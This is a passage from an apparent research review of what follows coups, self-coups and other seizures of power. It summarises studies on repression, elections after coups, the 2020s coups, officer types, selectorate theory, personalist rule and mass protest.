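Derpanopoulos and his coauthors used Fariss's human rights estimates to compare repression in the year before and the year after coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. Repression rose after coups that installed a new dictatorship and fell after coups that led to democracy. Coups that failed or only replaced the leader made no measurable difference. After the Cold War, the rise under new dictatorships was larger and the fall under democracies was clearer, so the outcomes of coups have become more varied as well as more often democratic.

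Comparing a country with itself over time guards against blaming coups for repression when repressive countries simply have more coups. But it does not prove that the coup caused the change, because a growing crisis may have led to both the coup and the crackdown.

To count deaths directly, the four researchers used records of individual incidents. They compared killings by governments and their supporters in the twelve months before and after 49 coup attempts. Thirty of the attempts failed, and the other 19 were the successful coups described earlier. Killings fell after only one attempt, which had failed. They rose after many others, in some cases steeply, especially where a new dictatorship took over.

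The increase in killings is less alarming than it sounds, because the median change was zero for every type of coup except those that only replaced the leader, and a single extreme case accounted for most of the increase in that group. With only seven new dictatorships and seven democratizations, one massacre can change the results, and the authors say they can't be statistically confident that killings rise. Killings also could not have fallen in the seven countries that became democracies, because none had any recorded killings by the government in the year before the coup. The number of countries that started at zero partly explains why there was only one decrease in 49 cases.

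Such figures can also miss the worst consequences, which may come later and from several armed groups. The 1999 coup in Côte d'Ivoire began about a decade of political violence that ended in foreign intervention. The average hides a few disasters like this, which may matter more than the typical case when estimating expected harm.

Other studies also find more repression after coups, and the increase depends partly on the kind of government overthrown. *Differences Matter*, which covers 1960 to 2010, finds that protection from abuses such as torture and killing worsens when an autocratic regime overthrows a democracy, although the effect fades over time. Aaskoven and Bjørnskov, whose *Repression after Coups* covers Latin America and the Caribbean back to 1920, find that repression increases more after coups against left-wing governments. They attribute this to unions and similar organisations,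 which often support such governments and could bring large crowds onto the streets, so the new rulers have more resistance to suppress. Dahl and Gleditsch also cite Lachapelle (2020), who links successful coups to greater repression.

If new rulers fear mass resistance, the level of violence after a coup depends partly on who would resist them, as well as on their own character. Low violence may mean that they had few opponents to suppress, rather than that they were mild. Chile's junta faced a large, organised left in 1973, while officers who remove an isolated dictator may meet little opposition.

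### Why some coup leaders hold elections

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why coup leaders hold elections they could lose: foreign pressure, a need for legitimacy, and fear of what happens to rulers removed by force.

Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, argues that foreign pressure pushed coup leaders to hold elections after the Cold War. During the Cold War, a coup leader who lost Western aid could often turn to the Soviet Union. That alternative suddenly disappeared, and in the 1990s the European Union, and later the United States, began to insist that new regimes quickly schedule elections or lose their aid. Leaders who depended on the money had to comply or find another way to pay their soldiers. Marinov and Goemans found that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after their coups.

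The same pressure would also change who attempts a coup. An officer who expects to have to hold elections will gain little from seizing power unless voters are likely to choose someone who suits that officer better than the current ruler. Officers with extreme aims would therefore be less likely to try. Goemans and Marinov offer this as one reason why coups became rarer after 1991. This also makes the 40 per cent figure harder to use as a base rate, because it describes coups by people who went ahead knowing that foreign governments would demand elections. A plotter who did not care about such demands might behave more like those of the 1960s.

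Chacha and Powell think ordinary commerce can have a similar effect without any threats. Coups frighten investors and trading partners, and soldiers are rarely good at managing a complex economy. Côte d'Ivoire had a coup in December 1999, and its income per person fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. In a study of more than 200 coups from 1950 to 2010, they found that democracy was more likely to follow in countries that traded heavily and relied more on contracts and banks than on cash. These factors predicted democratization much better than the ones scholars usually emphasise. This partly conflicts with the argument about aid, since Marinov and Goemans expect the best results in poor countries that depend on donors, while Chacha and Powell expect them in more developed economies.

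The need for legitimacy at home gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections. Their own coup has shown rivals that force can remove a government. Winning an election, or at least promising one, gives other officers and the public a reason to accept the new ruler. This works best when the public is already a threat, which is why Dahl and Gleditsch emphasise protest. But leaders only need to appear to have popular consent, and an unfair election can also give them that appearance.

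The third reason is personal safety. Miller found that only 2 per cent of leaders who left office by regular means were jailed or killed within a year, compared with 36.6 per cent of those removed irregularly. A junta leader who expects to lose power eventually may therefore prefer to leave through an election.

The gap of 34.6 points overstates what a particular dictator would gain by stepping down. Leaders who leave office by regular means include many who governed democracies and had committed no crimes anyone would want to punish. A general responsible for a massacre could hold an election, lose and go to prison. To avoid this risk in Niger, Djibo secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before the vote. Such bargains make a peaceful exit more likely, but they also let people go unpunished for seizing power.

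### The coups of the 2020s

Military takeovers became more frequent again after 2020, which tests whether the pattern of the 1990s and 2000s has lasted. Between 2020 and 2023, ten occurred in eight countries, counting Chad, where the army installed the son of a president who had died of battle wounds. All eight new governments promised elections or a limited transition.

| Country | Takeover | First firm promise | Position in early 2026 |
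|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020, May 2021 | Elections in February 2022 | No election; in July 2025 the junta leader received a renewable five-year term |
| Myanmar | February 2021 | Elections after a one-year emergency | Elections from December 2025 to January 2026, won by the army's party |
| Chad | April 2021 | Elections within 18 months | Election in May 2024, won by the junta leader |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Civilian rule by the end of 2024 | Election in December 2025, won by the junta leader |
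| Sudan | October 2021 | Elections in July 2023 | No election; civil war since April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Elections by July 2024 | No election; in May 2024 the junta extended its rule by five years |
| Niger | July 2023 | A transition of no more than three years | No election; in March 2025 the junta leader was sworn in for five years |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Elections in August 2025 | Election in April 2025, won by the junta leader |

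Four of the eight countries held national elections, and only Gabon did so on time. The leader of the takeover or the party allied with the army won each election. Mamady Doumbouya, who won in Guinea, had earlier promised not to stand. Myanmar's authorities had dissolved the party that won the last election before the coup. None of the eight countries had replaced its new rulers through an election, but a dataset that records only whether a competitive-looking election took place would make half of them look like successes.

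It is harder to say whether the rate of democratization has really fallen. Six of the ten takeovers removed a government that was not clearly democratic: those in Chad, Guinea, Sudan and Gabon, and the second takeovers in Mali and Burkina Faso. If each had a 40 per cent chance of leading to democracy within two years, the chance of none doing so would be about 5 per cent. Whether Gabon counts as a failure is arguable, though, because its election came within two years and was less tightly controlled than the others. If it counts as a success, the relevant figure is the chance of at most one success, which is about 23 per cent and far from conclusive evidence of a fall. Combining these six coups with the 19 from 1990 to 2014, and leaving out the years between, gives a democratization rate of roughly 30 per cent.

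The other four coups overthrew elected governments, in Mali, Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Niger. The change is more striking in these cases because democracies used to recover quickly. When soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president in 2012, The Monkey Cage reported some grounds for optimism, partly because the country depended on Western aid, and Mali held elections the following year. More than five years after the 2020 coup, it had still not held elections.

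Goemans's argument about foreign pressure may explain why the elections never came in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. That pressure depended on coup leaders having nowhere else to turn, but Mali's junta brought in Russian fighters and pushed out French troops, and Burkina Faso and Niger also moved closer to Russia. If this explanation is right, the better record after 1990 resulted from unusual international conditions and is weak evidence about coups in general. But all three countries were also fighting jihadist insurgencies, which gave their rulers another reason, or excuse, to delay a vote.

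More recent takeovers don't yet have a two-year record. In Madagascar, an army unit took power in October 2025 after weeks of protests and promised elections within two years. In Guinea-Bissau, officers seized power that November, a day before presidential election results were due, and announced a one-year transition.

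## How outcomes differ by who seized power

Overall rates for coups combine those led by very different people, from defence ministers to sergeants. Ranking outcomes by who seized power requires separate figures for each of these groups, and for presidents, rebels and invading armies. The data are best for army officers, and there are some for sitting leaders, but the evidence on rebels and foreign powers is mostly a handful of cases.

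### Senior officers and outsiders

Albrecht and colleagues built the CAM dataset to separate coups by political insiders from coups by outsiders. They define "elite officers" as those who already belong to the political leadership, namely defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy, air force or republican guard, and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else in uniform counts as a "combat officer", including generals without a political position.

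Egypt shows why CAM doesn't classify coups by rank alone. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser and his fellow officers overthrew the king. General Mohamed Naguib took part, but the plotters came from outside the ruling elite, so CAM records a combat officer coup. In 1954 Nasser, still a colonel but now a member of the junta, pushed Naguib aside, and CAM records an elite officer coup. Of the 381 coups in both CAM and De Bruin's list, a rule based on whether a general took part would classify 89 the opposite way.

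Elite officers succeeded in 76 per cent of their attempts to seize power and combat officers in 29 per cent. Combat officers made 60 per cent of all attempts but little more than a third of the successful ones. Senior officers can sound one another out in the course of their work and make a takeover look settled before anyone resists.

Albrecht and his coauthors analysed 4,009 country-years of autocratic rule since 1950 to test whether a recent coup made democratization or a new dictatorship more likely. They used a logit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event, and controlled for the type of dictatorship, the leader's time in office, income and growth, any earlier experience of democracy, the Cold War and the worldwide share of democracies. The odds in the table below are calculated from the published coefficients.

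| Coup by | Democratization: coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | New dictatorship: coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat officers | 0.80 (0.33) | 2.2 | 2.06 (0.30) | 7.9 |
| Elite officers | 0.50 (0.37) | 1.6 | 2.59 (0.32) | 13.3 |

Combat officer coups may be no better for democracy than elite coups. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that only combat officer coups help, because only their coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the two democratization coefficients differ by about 0.3, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 if the estimates are independent. The difference for new dictatorships is also too uncertain to settle the question. The team finds the same pattern when it reruns the models of three earlier studies, but those models cover many of the same coups.

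The main estimates also include failed coups, and combat officers fail far more often. A failed coup usually leaves the regime in place, so the estimates probably understate how much changes when combat officers succeed, whether the change is towards democracy or a new dictatorship.

The reasoning behind the distinction is easier to accept than the estimate. Elite officers already benefit from the regime, so they stage coups to take a larger share of power, as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria in 1970, or to stop reforms that threaten them. Combat officers can win only by breaking up the ruling group, and the uncertainty that follows leaves room for elections even if the officers are not democrats. A coup by mostly junior officers led to democracy in Portugal in 1974, but Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt, which also came from outside the elite, led to decades of dictatorship.

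Military rule is also a poor predictor of policy. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) reject, for military rulers, the common assumption that dictators act on behalf of the rich. Peru's military government redistributed wealth after 1968, while other juntas protected the existing order. Geddes and her colleagues see a clearer difference between officers who govern as a group and military strongmen, whose rule rarely ends in democracy.

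### Coups during mass uprisings

Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, argue that when the army removes a dictator during a mass uprising, senior officers are usually trying to prevent a revolution, even though they may appear to have joined it. They identified 77 uprisings against non-democratic governments between 1945 and 2014. Each involved more than 50,000 people or 3 per cent of the population, drew on more than one social group, and lasted at least a week unless a resignation or violent repression ended it sooner. Armies staged coups in 22 of these uprisings. All 22 succeeded, and elite officers led 18 of them.

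Senior officers could lose their positions if the whole regime falls, and they may be able to save it by removing the leader. In Egypt in 2011, the generals removed Hosni Mubarak after huge protests and kept control of the transition. Leaders removed this way had held office for ten and a half years on average, about twice as long as those removed in other coups. Their regimes were well established, and the officers had a lot to preserve.

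Koehler and Albrecht tested the argument by adding uprisings to Thyne and Powell's model of democratization. A recent uprising had a coefficient of 2.15, which multiplies the odds of democratization by 8.6. A coup during an uprising had a coefficient of −2.11, which almost cancels that gain. Every recent successful coup also had a coefficient of 0.72, so the three add up to 0.76 for an uprising with a successful coup. The odds of democratization are then about 2.1 times those in a dictatorship that had neither.

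Koehler and Albrecht write that such coups "promote autocracy". That is true compared with uprisings that run their course without a coup, but a country where the army steps in during an uprising still has somewhat better prospects for democracy than a dictatorship with no uprising. The estimate may also exaggerate the harm, because armies choose when to intervene. Officers have less reason to act where a ruler has already agreed to free elections and they can accept the result, and such a country counts as an uprising without a coup.

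They also find that coups during uprisings lead to more unrest. Severe instability followed 4 of the 17 such coups in their follow-up data, compared with 18 of 155 other coups. After adjustment for regime type, income and earlier unrest, the risk was six times as high, but this estimate deserves little weight because it depends on four cases.

Dahl and Gleditsch are more hopeful. They found that mass protest helps to steer countries towards democracy after a coup. The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they study different cases. Koehler and Albrecht consider only very large uprisings. Their cases include Thailand in 2006 and Egypt in 2013, where the crowds wanted to remove an elected leader, but also Mali in 1991, where free elections followed the next year.

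### Sitting leaders

A president who tries to seize more power already commands the army and the ministries. In a December 2024 article for Asia Times, John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped create the Colpus data, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. A third of the 46 took place in the most recent decade. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40 per cent targeted elections. Chin and Wright leave out power grabs that follow legal procedure, such as the court ruling that let Evo Morales run again in Bolivia.

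A self-coup that fails usually ends the leader's career. Of the leaders who failed, only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than another year, and he had to agree to early elections in which he would not stand. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, all 190 legislators present voted to end it, including 18 from his own party, and he lost office within months.

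Zhu Qi's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, compares the aftermath of self-coups and ordinary coups directly. It counts a self-coup when a leader stays in office beyond the constitutional limit by extra-constitutional means, which gives 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 of them successful. A successful coup lowered a country's Polity score by about 2.1 points in the year it happened, and the score then rose by about 1.9 points over the next three years. After a successful self-coup, the score fell by 1.3 points and showed no measurable recovery. (The thesis sometimes describes the longer period as two years, but its formula uses three.)

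In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress in 1992 and the country's score fell from 8 to −4. It rose to −1 after he introduced a new constitution the next year, and stayed there for the rest of his presidency. Belarus fell from 8 to −7 within two years of Alexander Lukashenko's election in 1994 and never recovered. Most leaders who carry out a self-coup want to remove limits on their own power, so they have little reason to restore them, whereas a new ruler brought in by a coup may need elections to gain legitimacy.

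Part of the rebound after coups is only democracies recovering. The average for self-coups is also misleading, because about two-thirds of them happened in countries that were already authoritarian and had little democracy to lose. China's score, for example, was −7 both before and after it abolished presidential term limits in 2018. If such cases contributed nothing to the average fall of 1.3 points, the average fall in the remaining third would be almost 4 points.

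Zhu's list also contains some very mild cases. Presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia changed their constitutions to allow re-election and later stepped down, and their countries' scores stayed the same. Few people would call these seizures of power, and a stricter definition would make the typical self-coup look worse.

Foreign pressure seems to work less well against sitting leaders who seize power. In an illustrative analysis of his 147 cases, Goldsmith finds that economic aid tends to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup, unlike after an ordinary coup. One likely reason is that many donors have laws that suspend aid after a military coup but few have them for self-coups, so the money keeps coming and the ruler can use it to stay in power.

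### Gradual takeovers by elected leaders

Elected leaders now destroy more democracies than soldiers do. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, attributes 64 per cent of the democratic breakdowns of the 2010s to power grabs by incumbents and 36 per cent to coups. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* traces these power grabs to parties that exist mainly to advance one politician's career, because their members have neither the means nor much reason to stop that politician from taking more power.

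How often this leads to personalist rule depends on which leaders are counted. Baturo, Kenny and Balta (2024), in *Leaders' Experience and the Transition from Populism to Dictatorship*, write that populist leaders often weaken the checks on their office but rarely become personalist autocrats. Their claim covers all populist leaders, including the many who lose elections or meet effective resistance. The share could be far higher among leaders who have already dismantled a democracy. According to Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that personalist regimes grew from 23 per cent of dictatorships in 1988 to 40 per cent by the time they wrote. But the rise could also have come from coups, or from party dictatorships in which one person took control. None of these figures gives the share of completed takeovers that end in personalist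 rule.

Sitting leaders can also use their position to open a regime up. According to *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026), incumbents led or helped to lead about 35 per cent of regime changes between 1789 and 2019, including some negotiated moves to democracy. Non-violent mass movements tend to come before incumbent-led changes whether or not they bring more democracy. Violent movements tend to come only before those that don't, such as self-coups, although this result is less robust. This may be because violence unites the elite and gives the leader an excuse. A list of self-coups leaves out leaders who faced the same pressure and conceded, so it can't show what incumbents in general do under threat.

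### Why armies go along with presidents

Most self-coups need the army's help, or at least its acceptance. Attempts failed in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 after the armed forces refused to back the president. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, argues that powerful, politicised armies stage coups themselves, while weak armies that have stayed out of politics are more likely to obey a president who tells them to close parliament.

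One reason is self-interest, since a neglected army gains more from small favours than one that already has wealth and influence. In Tunisia, for example, President Kais Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the response to Covid-19, and promoted senior officers to ranks they had rarely reached, all before he shut down parliament in July 2021.

The other reason is professional training. Officers who have learned never to interfere in politics may regard disobeying the president as interference. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have been a political intervention. Obedience to civilians therefore protects a country against coups by its generals but can leave it exposed to a power grab by its president. Grewal proposes legal channels for officers to refer a doubtful order to a court, so they would not have to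 choose between obeying it and judging for themselves whether it is constitutional.

Whether security forces refuse orders also depends on who holds their senior posts. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, Yoon had politicised South Korea's security services before he declared martial law, and elite units deployed to key institutions that night. The attempt still collapsed within hours.

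### Rebels, revolutionaries and foreign powers

Coups account for 45 per cent of the 280 autocratic regimes that took power between 1945 and 2010, according to Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. The origins of the rest include civil wars, foreign intervention, and elected parties that changed the rules to stay in office.

Regimes born in violent revolution can last a long time. Soviet rule lasted 74 years, and the Chinese Communist Party has ruled for more than 75. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that this durability comes from the conflict that follows the revolution. Radical policies such as seizing land provoke civil war or foreign attack. A regime that survives emerges with a disciplined party and a loyal army, and it has destroyed the churches, landowners and rival parties around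 which an opposition could form.

On this account, much of the violence that makes revolutionary rule so severe also makes it durable, so severity and persistence would tend to rise together even though they are scored separately in a ranking. The same radicalism can also destroy a regime early. The Khmer Rouge attacked Vietnam as well as their own population, and a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power in January 1979, after less than four years. Nicaragua's Sandinistas took power by force in 1979 but allowed some opposition, and they lost an election in 1990.

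Rebels can rule for decades without transforming society. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022), a study of rebel regimes in Africa, Anne Meng and Jack Paine argue that years of fighting together let leaders trust their commanders with real power. A former rebel can appoint an old comrade as a strong defence minister with much less risk of a coup than a civilian dictator would face. Yoweri Museveni captured Uganda's capital with a rebel army in 1986 and won another presidential term in January 2026. However, most rebellions lose, and those that win have usually already beaten their strongest enemy, so some of their durability may come from that victory rather than from how they govern.

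When a foreign power imposes a government, the outcome varies with what that power intends and how long it stays. The communist governments that the Soviet Union installed in eastern Europe lasted about forty years, then fell within months of one another once Moscow would no longer defend them. The United States invaded Panama in 1989 and installed the winner of an election that the dictator Manuel Noriega had annulled. Panama has held competitive elections since. In Uganda, the removal of Idi Amin led to a disputed election in 1980, a civil war with mass killings of civilians, and another coup in 1985. These cases differ so much that their average would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

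### Different actors strike different regimes

People who seize power choose when to act, and where they can succeed varies. Timoneda notes that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts happen in dictatorships. The CAM estimates cover only dictatorships, while Chin and Wright's 46 self-coups all happened under elected leaders. Comparing the two directly would make presidents look worse than generals, partly because the presidents' countries had more democracy to lose.

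Poverty similarly complicates comparisons between coups. Chin and colleagues find that it raises the risk of coups that change the regime but not of coups that only replace the leader. Poor countries also find it harder to sustain democracy. If outsiders mostly strike in poor countries and insiders in richer ones, outcomes could differ because of the countries rather than the plotters. The CAM model adjusts for income, but no model can adjust for everything that brings a particular group of officers to power.

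Statistical controls can also remove too much of the difference between groups of leaders. In Zhu's simplest survival model, leaders who came to power in a coup faced a 77 per cent higher risk of removal than leaders who took office by regular means. When the model took account of changing political and economic conditions, the excess risk fell to 26 per cent for coup leaders and was 22 per cent for leaders who had carried out a self-coup. Neither figure could be distinguished from zero. Regime type mattered much more. Leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk of those in dominant-party regimes, and personalist leaders nearly twice.

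Zhu concludes that regime type, not the route to power, determines how long leaders last. But coups often create military regimes, so holding regime type constant removes one of the main ways a coup could shorten a leader's time in office. The analysis also excludes leaders who lasted less than 180 days, many of whom came to power in coups. Forecasting how long a particular usurper will last requires the total effect of the route to power, including its effect through the kind of regime the usurper is likely to build.

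An earlier draft, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, used a longer list of cases and put the average time in office after a self-coup at about 10.8 years. This is the leader's tenure, and the regime may last longer.

The table below shows the evidence by actor. A dash means that none of these studies gives a comparable figure. The repression column is nearly empty because researchers studying repression have mostly grouped coups by their result, such as a new dictatorship, rather than by who carried them out.

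| Who took power | Chance of democratization | Repression | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | Odds about 1.6 times those without a recent coup; could be no effect | — | — |
| Combat officers | Odds about 2.2 times those without a recent coup | — | — |
| Officers during a mass uprising | Odds about 2.1 times those with neither an uprising nor a coup; 8.6 times after an uprising alone | — | Severe unrest followed 4 of 17 coups |
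| Sitting leaders, by self-coup | No rate; democracy scores did not recover within three years | — | Leader stayed about 10.8 more years on average, in an early draft |
| Elected leaders, gradually | — | — | — |
| Rebels and revolutionaries | No rate; rare for decades in the longest-lived regimes | No rate; mass killing in some cases | Often decades, but some fell within a few years |
| Foreign powers | No rate; results range from Panama to eastern Europe | — | No rate; may depend on continued foreign support |

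## How outcomes differ by the breadth of the coalition

The breadth of a seizure of power can mean the number of people who carry it out, the number whose cooperation the ruler needs afterwards, or the share of the public that takes to the streets. These measures can differ widely. In 1974 a few officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, mainly to end its colonial wars. Huge crowds then came out to celebrate, and public mobilization helped decide what followed. Dahl and Gleditsch note that rallies against the communists the following year strengthened the moderates in the army. In Iran, by contrast, millions marched against the Shah before his fall in 1979, but within a few years a narrow group of clerics had pushed out their liberal and left-wing partners.

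Coup plotters sometimes need the cooperation of more people than they would like. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many conscripts heard de Gaulle's appeal to the troops on transistor radios and refused to follow the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days. Conscripts have homes and jobs to return to, so they may gain less from a coup than career soldiers do. But we can't tell from one failed coup whether countries with conscript armies fare better after a coup succeeds.

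### Selectorate theory

The best-known theory of why the size of a ruling coalition matters comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. It defines the "selectorate" as everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" as the members of the selectorate who make up the ruling coalition. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a recorded talk from Harvard's Growth Lab, also applies the theory to companies, where the selectorate includes voting shareholders.

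Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose a ruler of 100,000 people has $10 million to spend. The ruler could build a water system worth $1,500 to each resident ($150 million in all) or divide the money among the members of the coalition.

| Size of ruling coalition | Cash for each member | Value of the water system to each member |
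|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,500 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

Only the largest coalition would prefer the water system. Coalitions begin to prefer it at about 6,700 members, when each member's share of the cash falls below the $1,500 that the water system is worth to them. Even a coalition of 10,000 would turn down a clinic that cost the same and was worth $500 to each resident, though the clinic's total value would be five times its cost. Going from ten supporters to a hundred makes no difference to the public, since both groups take the cash.

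The ruler may not have to hand over all of the money, because a rival who promises supporters a reward for switching sides may choose other people once in power. If a ruler needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, and a rival would eventually pick at random, someone who defects has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place. With a selectorate of 20, the chance is 50 per cent, and the ruler has to pay more to keep people loyal. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* calls this effect a norm of loyalty, which lets leaders do less for their supporters and still survive. On this theory, a dictator is safest with a small coalition that can easily be replaced from a large pool.

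The book tests these ideas on many outcomes, from government spending to life expectancy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) shows a serious mistake in the tests. Coalition size and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8, partly because the book derives coalition size from Polity and similar data. To separate the two, the book estimates how much of each country's democracy score its coalition size can predict, and controls only for the remainder. This credits coalition size with everything the two have in common, exactly as leaving democracy out would.

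In the original analysis, countries with larger coalitions had higher public spending as a share of the economy, with a coefficient of 2.32. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, the coefficient became −4.47, so larger coalitions go with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. They also consider the book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest to be more than four times too high.

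*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), by Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, concedes the error and reports new tests without the faulty method. The tests found the predicted relationship for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, coalition size explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

The reply upholds the broad pattern but helps little in comparing very small coalitions. The original measure has only five levels and is based on institutional features, such as how openly a country recruits its leaders, so it can't distinguish a dictator who needs ten people from one who needs a hundred. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions whether the theory's concepts suit dictatorships at all, since many have no working rules for changing leaders and it can be unclear who belongs to the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith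 (2022) built a newer measure from V-Dem's ratings in *A new indicator of coalition size*, but these ratings also describe institutions and don't count supporters.

### Personalist rule

Studies of personalist rule come closer to comparing one ruler with several. In Geddes, Wright and Frantz's regime data, personalist dictatorships are less likely to give way to democracy than those run by a party or by officers as a group, and more likely to end in violence. The people around a personalist ruler have few good alternatives to keeping that ruler in power. Officers can return to the barracks and a ruling party can compete in elections, but a dictator's relatives and friends may lose everything when the dictator falls.

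Personalist rule also tends to be harsher. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu found in 2020 that repression increased as dictators took more power for themselves. Their measure of personal power varies by year, so they could follow rulers who gradually took control from their colleagues. Tracking such changes gives better evidence than comparing different countries, such as North Korea and Singapore, although a growing threat to the regime could lead a ruler both to purge colleagues and to repress the public.

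Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that personalist dictators started more international conflicts than civilian leaders who answered to a strong party elite. Military juntas did too, so having several rulers does not by itself prevent aggression. Argentina's three-man junta, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Officers may trust force more than party officials do, and a group of them can share a mistaken view of how an enemy will respond.

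The economic evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu found that personalist regimes grew more slowly than autocracies with stronger institutions. It is hard to know how much of the difference the rulers caused, because personal rule is easiest to establish where institutions are already weak, and weak institutions slow growth under any ruler.

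### How rulers escape power-sharing

Many personalist rulers began as one member of a group. Milan Svolik, a political scientist, argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that power-sharing in dictatorships is fragile because no court or voter can enforce the bargain. The ruler's colleagues can only threaten to rebel. This threat is real. Svolik estimates that coups accounted for 68 per cent of non-constitutional exits by non-democratic rulers between 1946 and 2008. But rebellion is dangerous, and a ruler who takes power in small steps may never provoke it.

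Suppose a colleague's position is worth 100, and each step by the ruler takes away 10. Rebelling against the first step has a 60 per cent chance of restoring the full 100 and otherwise leaves the colleague with nothing, so it is worth 60 on average. Accepting the loss leaves 90, so the colleague accepts. The ruler uses the new power to make rebellion harder, and its chance of success falls by ten percentage points with every step. By the fifth step, the colleague must choose between a position worth 50 and a 20 per cent chance of 100. Accepting is the better choice each time, so the ruler eventually gains nearly everything.

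Colleagues who looked ahead would resist the first step, but they would have to notice it and trust one another to act. In Svolik's account, a ruler who gets far enough becomes an "established" autocrat whom colleagues can no longer credibly threaten. Stalin reached that position. In 1934 a Communist Party congress elected 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee, and according to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of them.

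Regular party meetings and fixed rules make such moves easier to spot. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that party autocracies are more stable than military ones, even though dictators of all kinds want to stay in office and profit from it. A party with its own career ladder gives ambitious people a reason to wait for promotion instead of plotting, as long as the dictator can't rewrite the rules at will.

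Alastair Smith (2023), who helped develop selectorate theory, writes that leaders should enlarge their coalition when revolt is the main threat and shrink it when they mostly fear a coup. A mobilized public could therefore push a ruler towards democracy, while plotting among colleagues would push the ruler away from it.

### Crowds after a coup

Dahl and Gleditsch found that protest helps to steer countries towards democracy after a coup. They combined Powell and Thyne's coup list with data on non-violent campaigns of more than 1,000 people demanding a change of regime, for every country from 1950 to 2019. About 13 per cent of coup attempts came in the same calendar year as such a campaign, and about 40 per cent within four years of one.

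Dahl and Gleditsch studied the yearly change in a country's Polity score. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, growth, armed conflict, the leader's time in office and other factors. They assumed that the influence of a coup or campaign halves every two years.

The table adds up their published coefficients to give the predicted change in the first year, when a coup and a campaign happen together. "Non-democracies" are countries with a Polity score below 7.

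| Event | Non-democracies | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization without a coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Failed coup without mobilization | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Successful coup without mobilization | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Failed coup with mobilization | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Successful coup with mobilization | +1.7 | +0.1 |

The model predicts a fall of about 2 points over four years after a successful coup without mobilization, and a rise of about 6 after a failed coup with mobilization. Dahl and Gleditsch think that a divided regime has more to fear from a crowd, because soldiers may refuse to fire on it and a rival may try to lead it. Concessions then become safer than repression. Without a crowd, the new ruler mainly has to worry about other members of the elite, and can purge them or pay them off.

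Among non-democracies, mobilization turns the effect of a successful coup from clearly negative to positive. When Dahl and Gleditsch include established democracies, mobilization only cancels the negative effect, perhaps because some crowds in democracies want the army to remove an elected leader. The estimate that includes democracies is more relevant to a seizure of power in the United States or Britain, but it is very uncertain.

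Researchers can't assign protests at random, either. People are more likely to risk a march when the regime already looks weak, and a weak regime might have had to reform anyway. Plotters can also call for protests themselves. When Robert Mugabe refused to resign in Zimbabwe in 2017, the army encouraged people to demonstrate against him. He resigned within days, and the same party stayed in power.

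The effect of mass mobilization also depends on what the crowd wants. Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022), in *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change*, used expert ratings to separate demonstrations for democracy from those for autocracy in about 170 countries since 1900. Authoritarian regimes that had begun to liberalise had a 25 per cent chance of becoming democracies without pro-democracy mobilization, and an almost 50 per cent chance with frequent, large pro-democracy protests. Mobilization for autocracy was associated with lower democracy scores. A coup leader who can draw large crowds of supporters has a broad following in one sense, but those crowds make democracy less likely.

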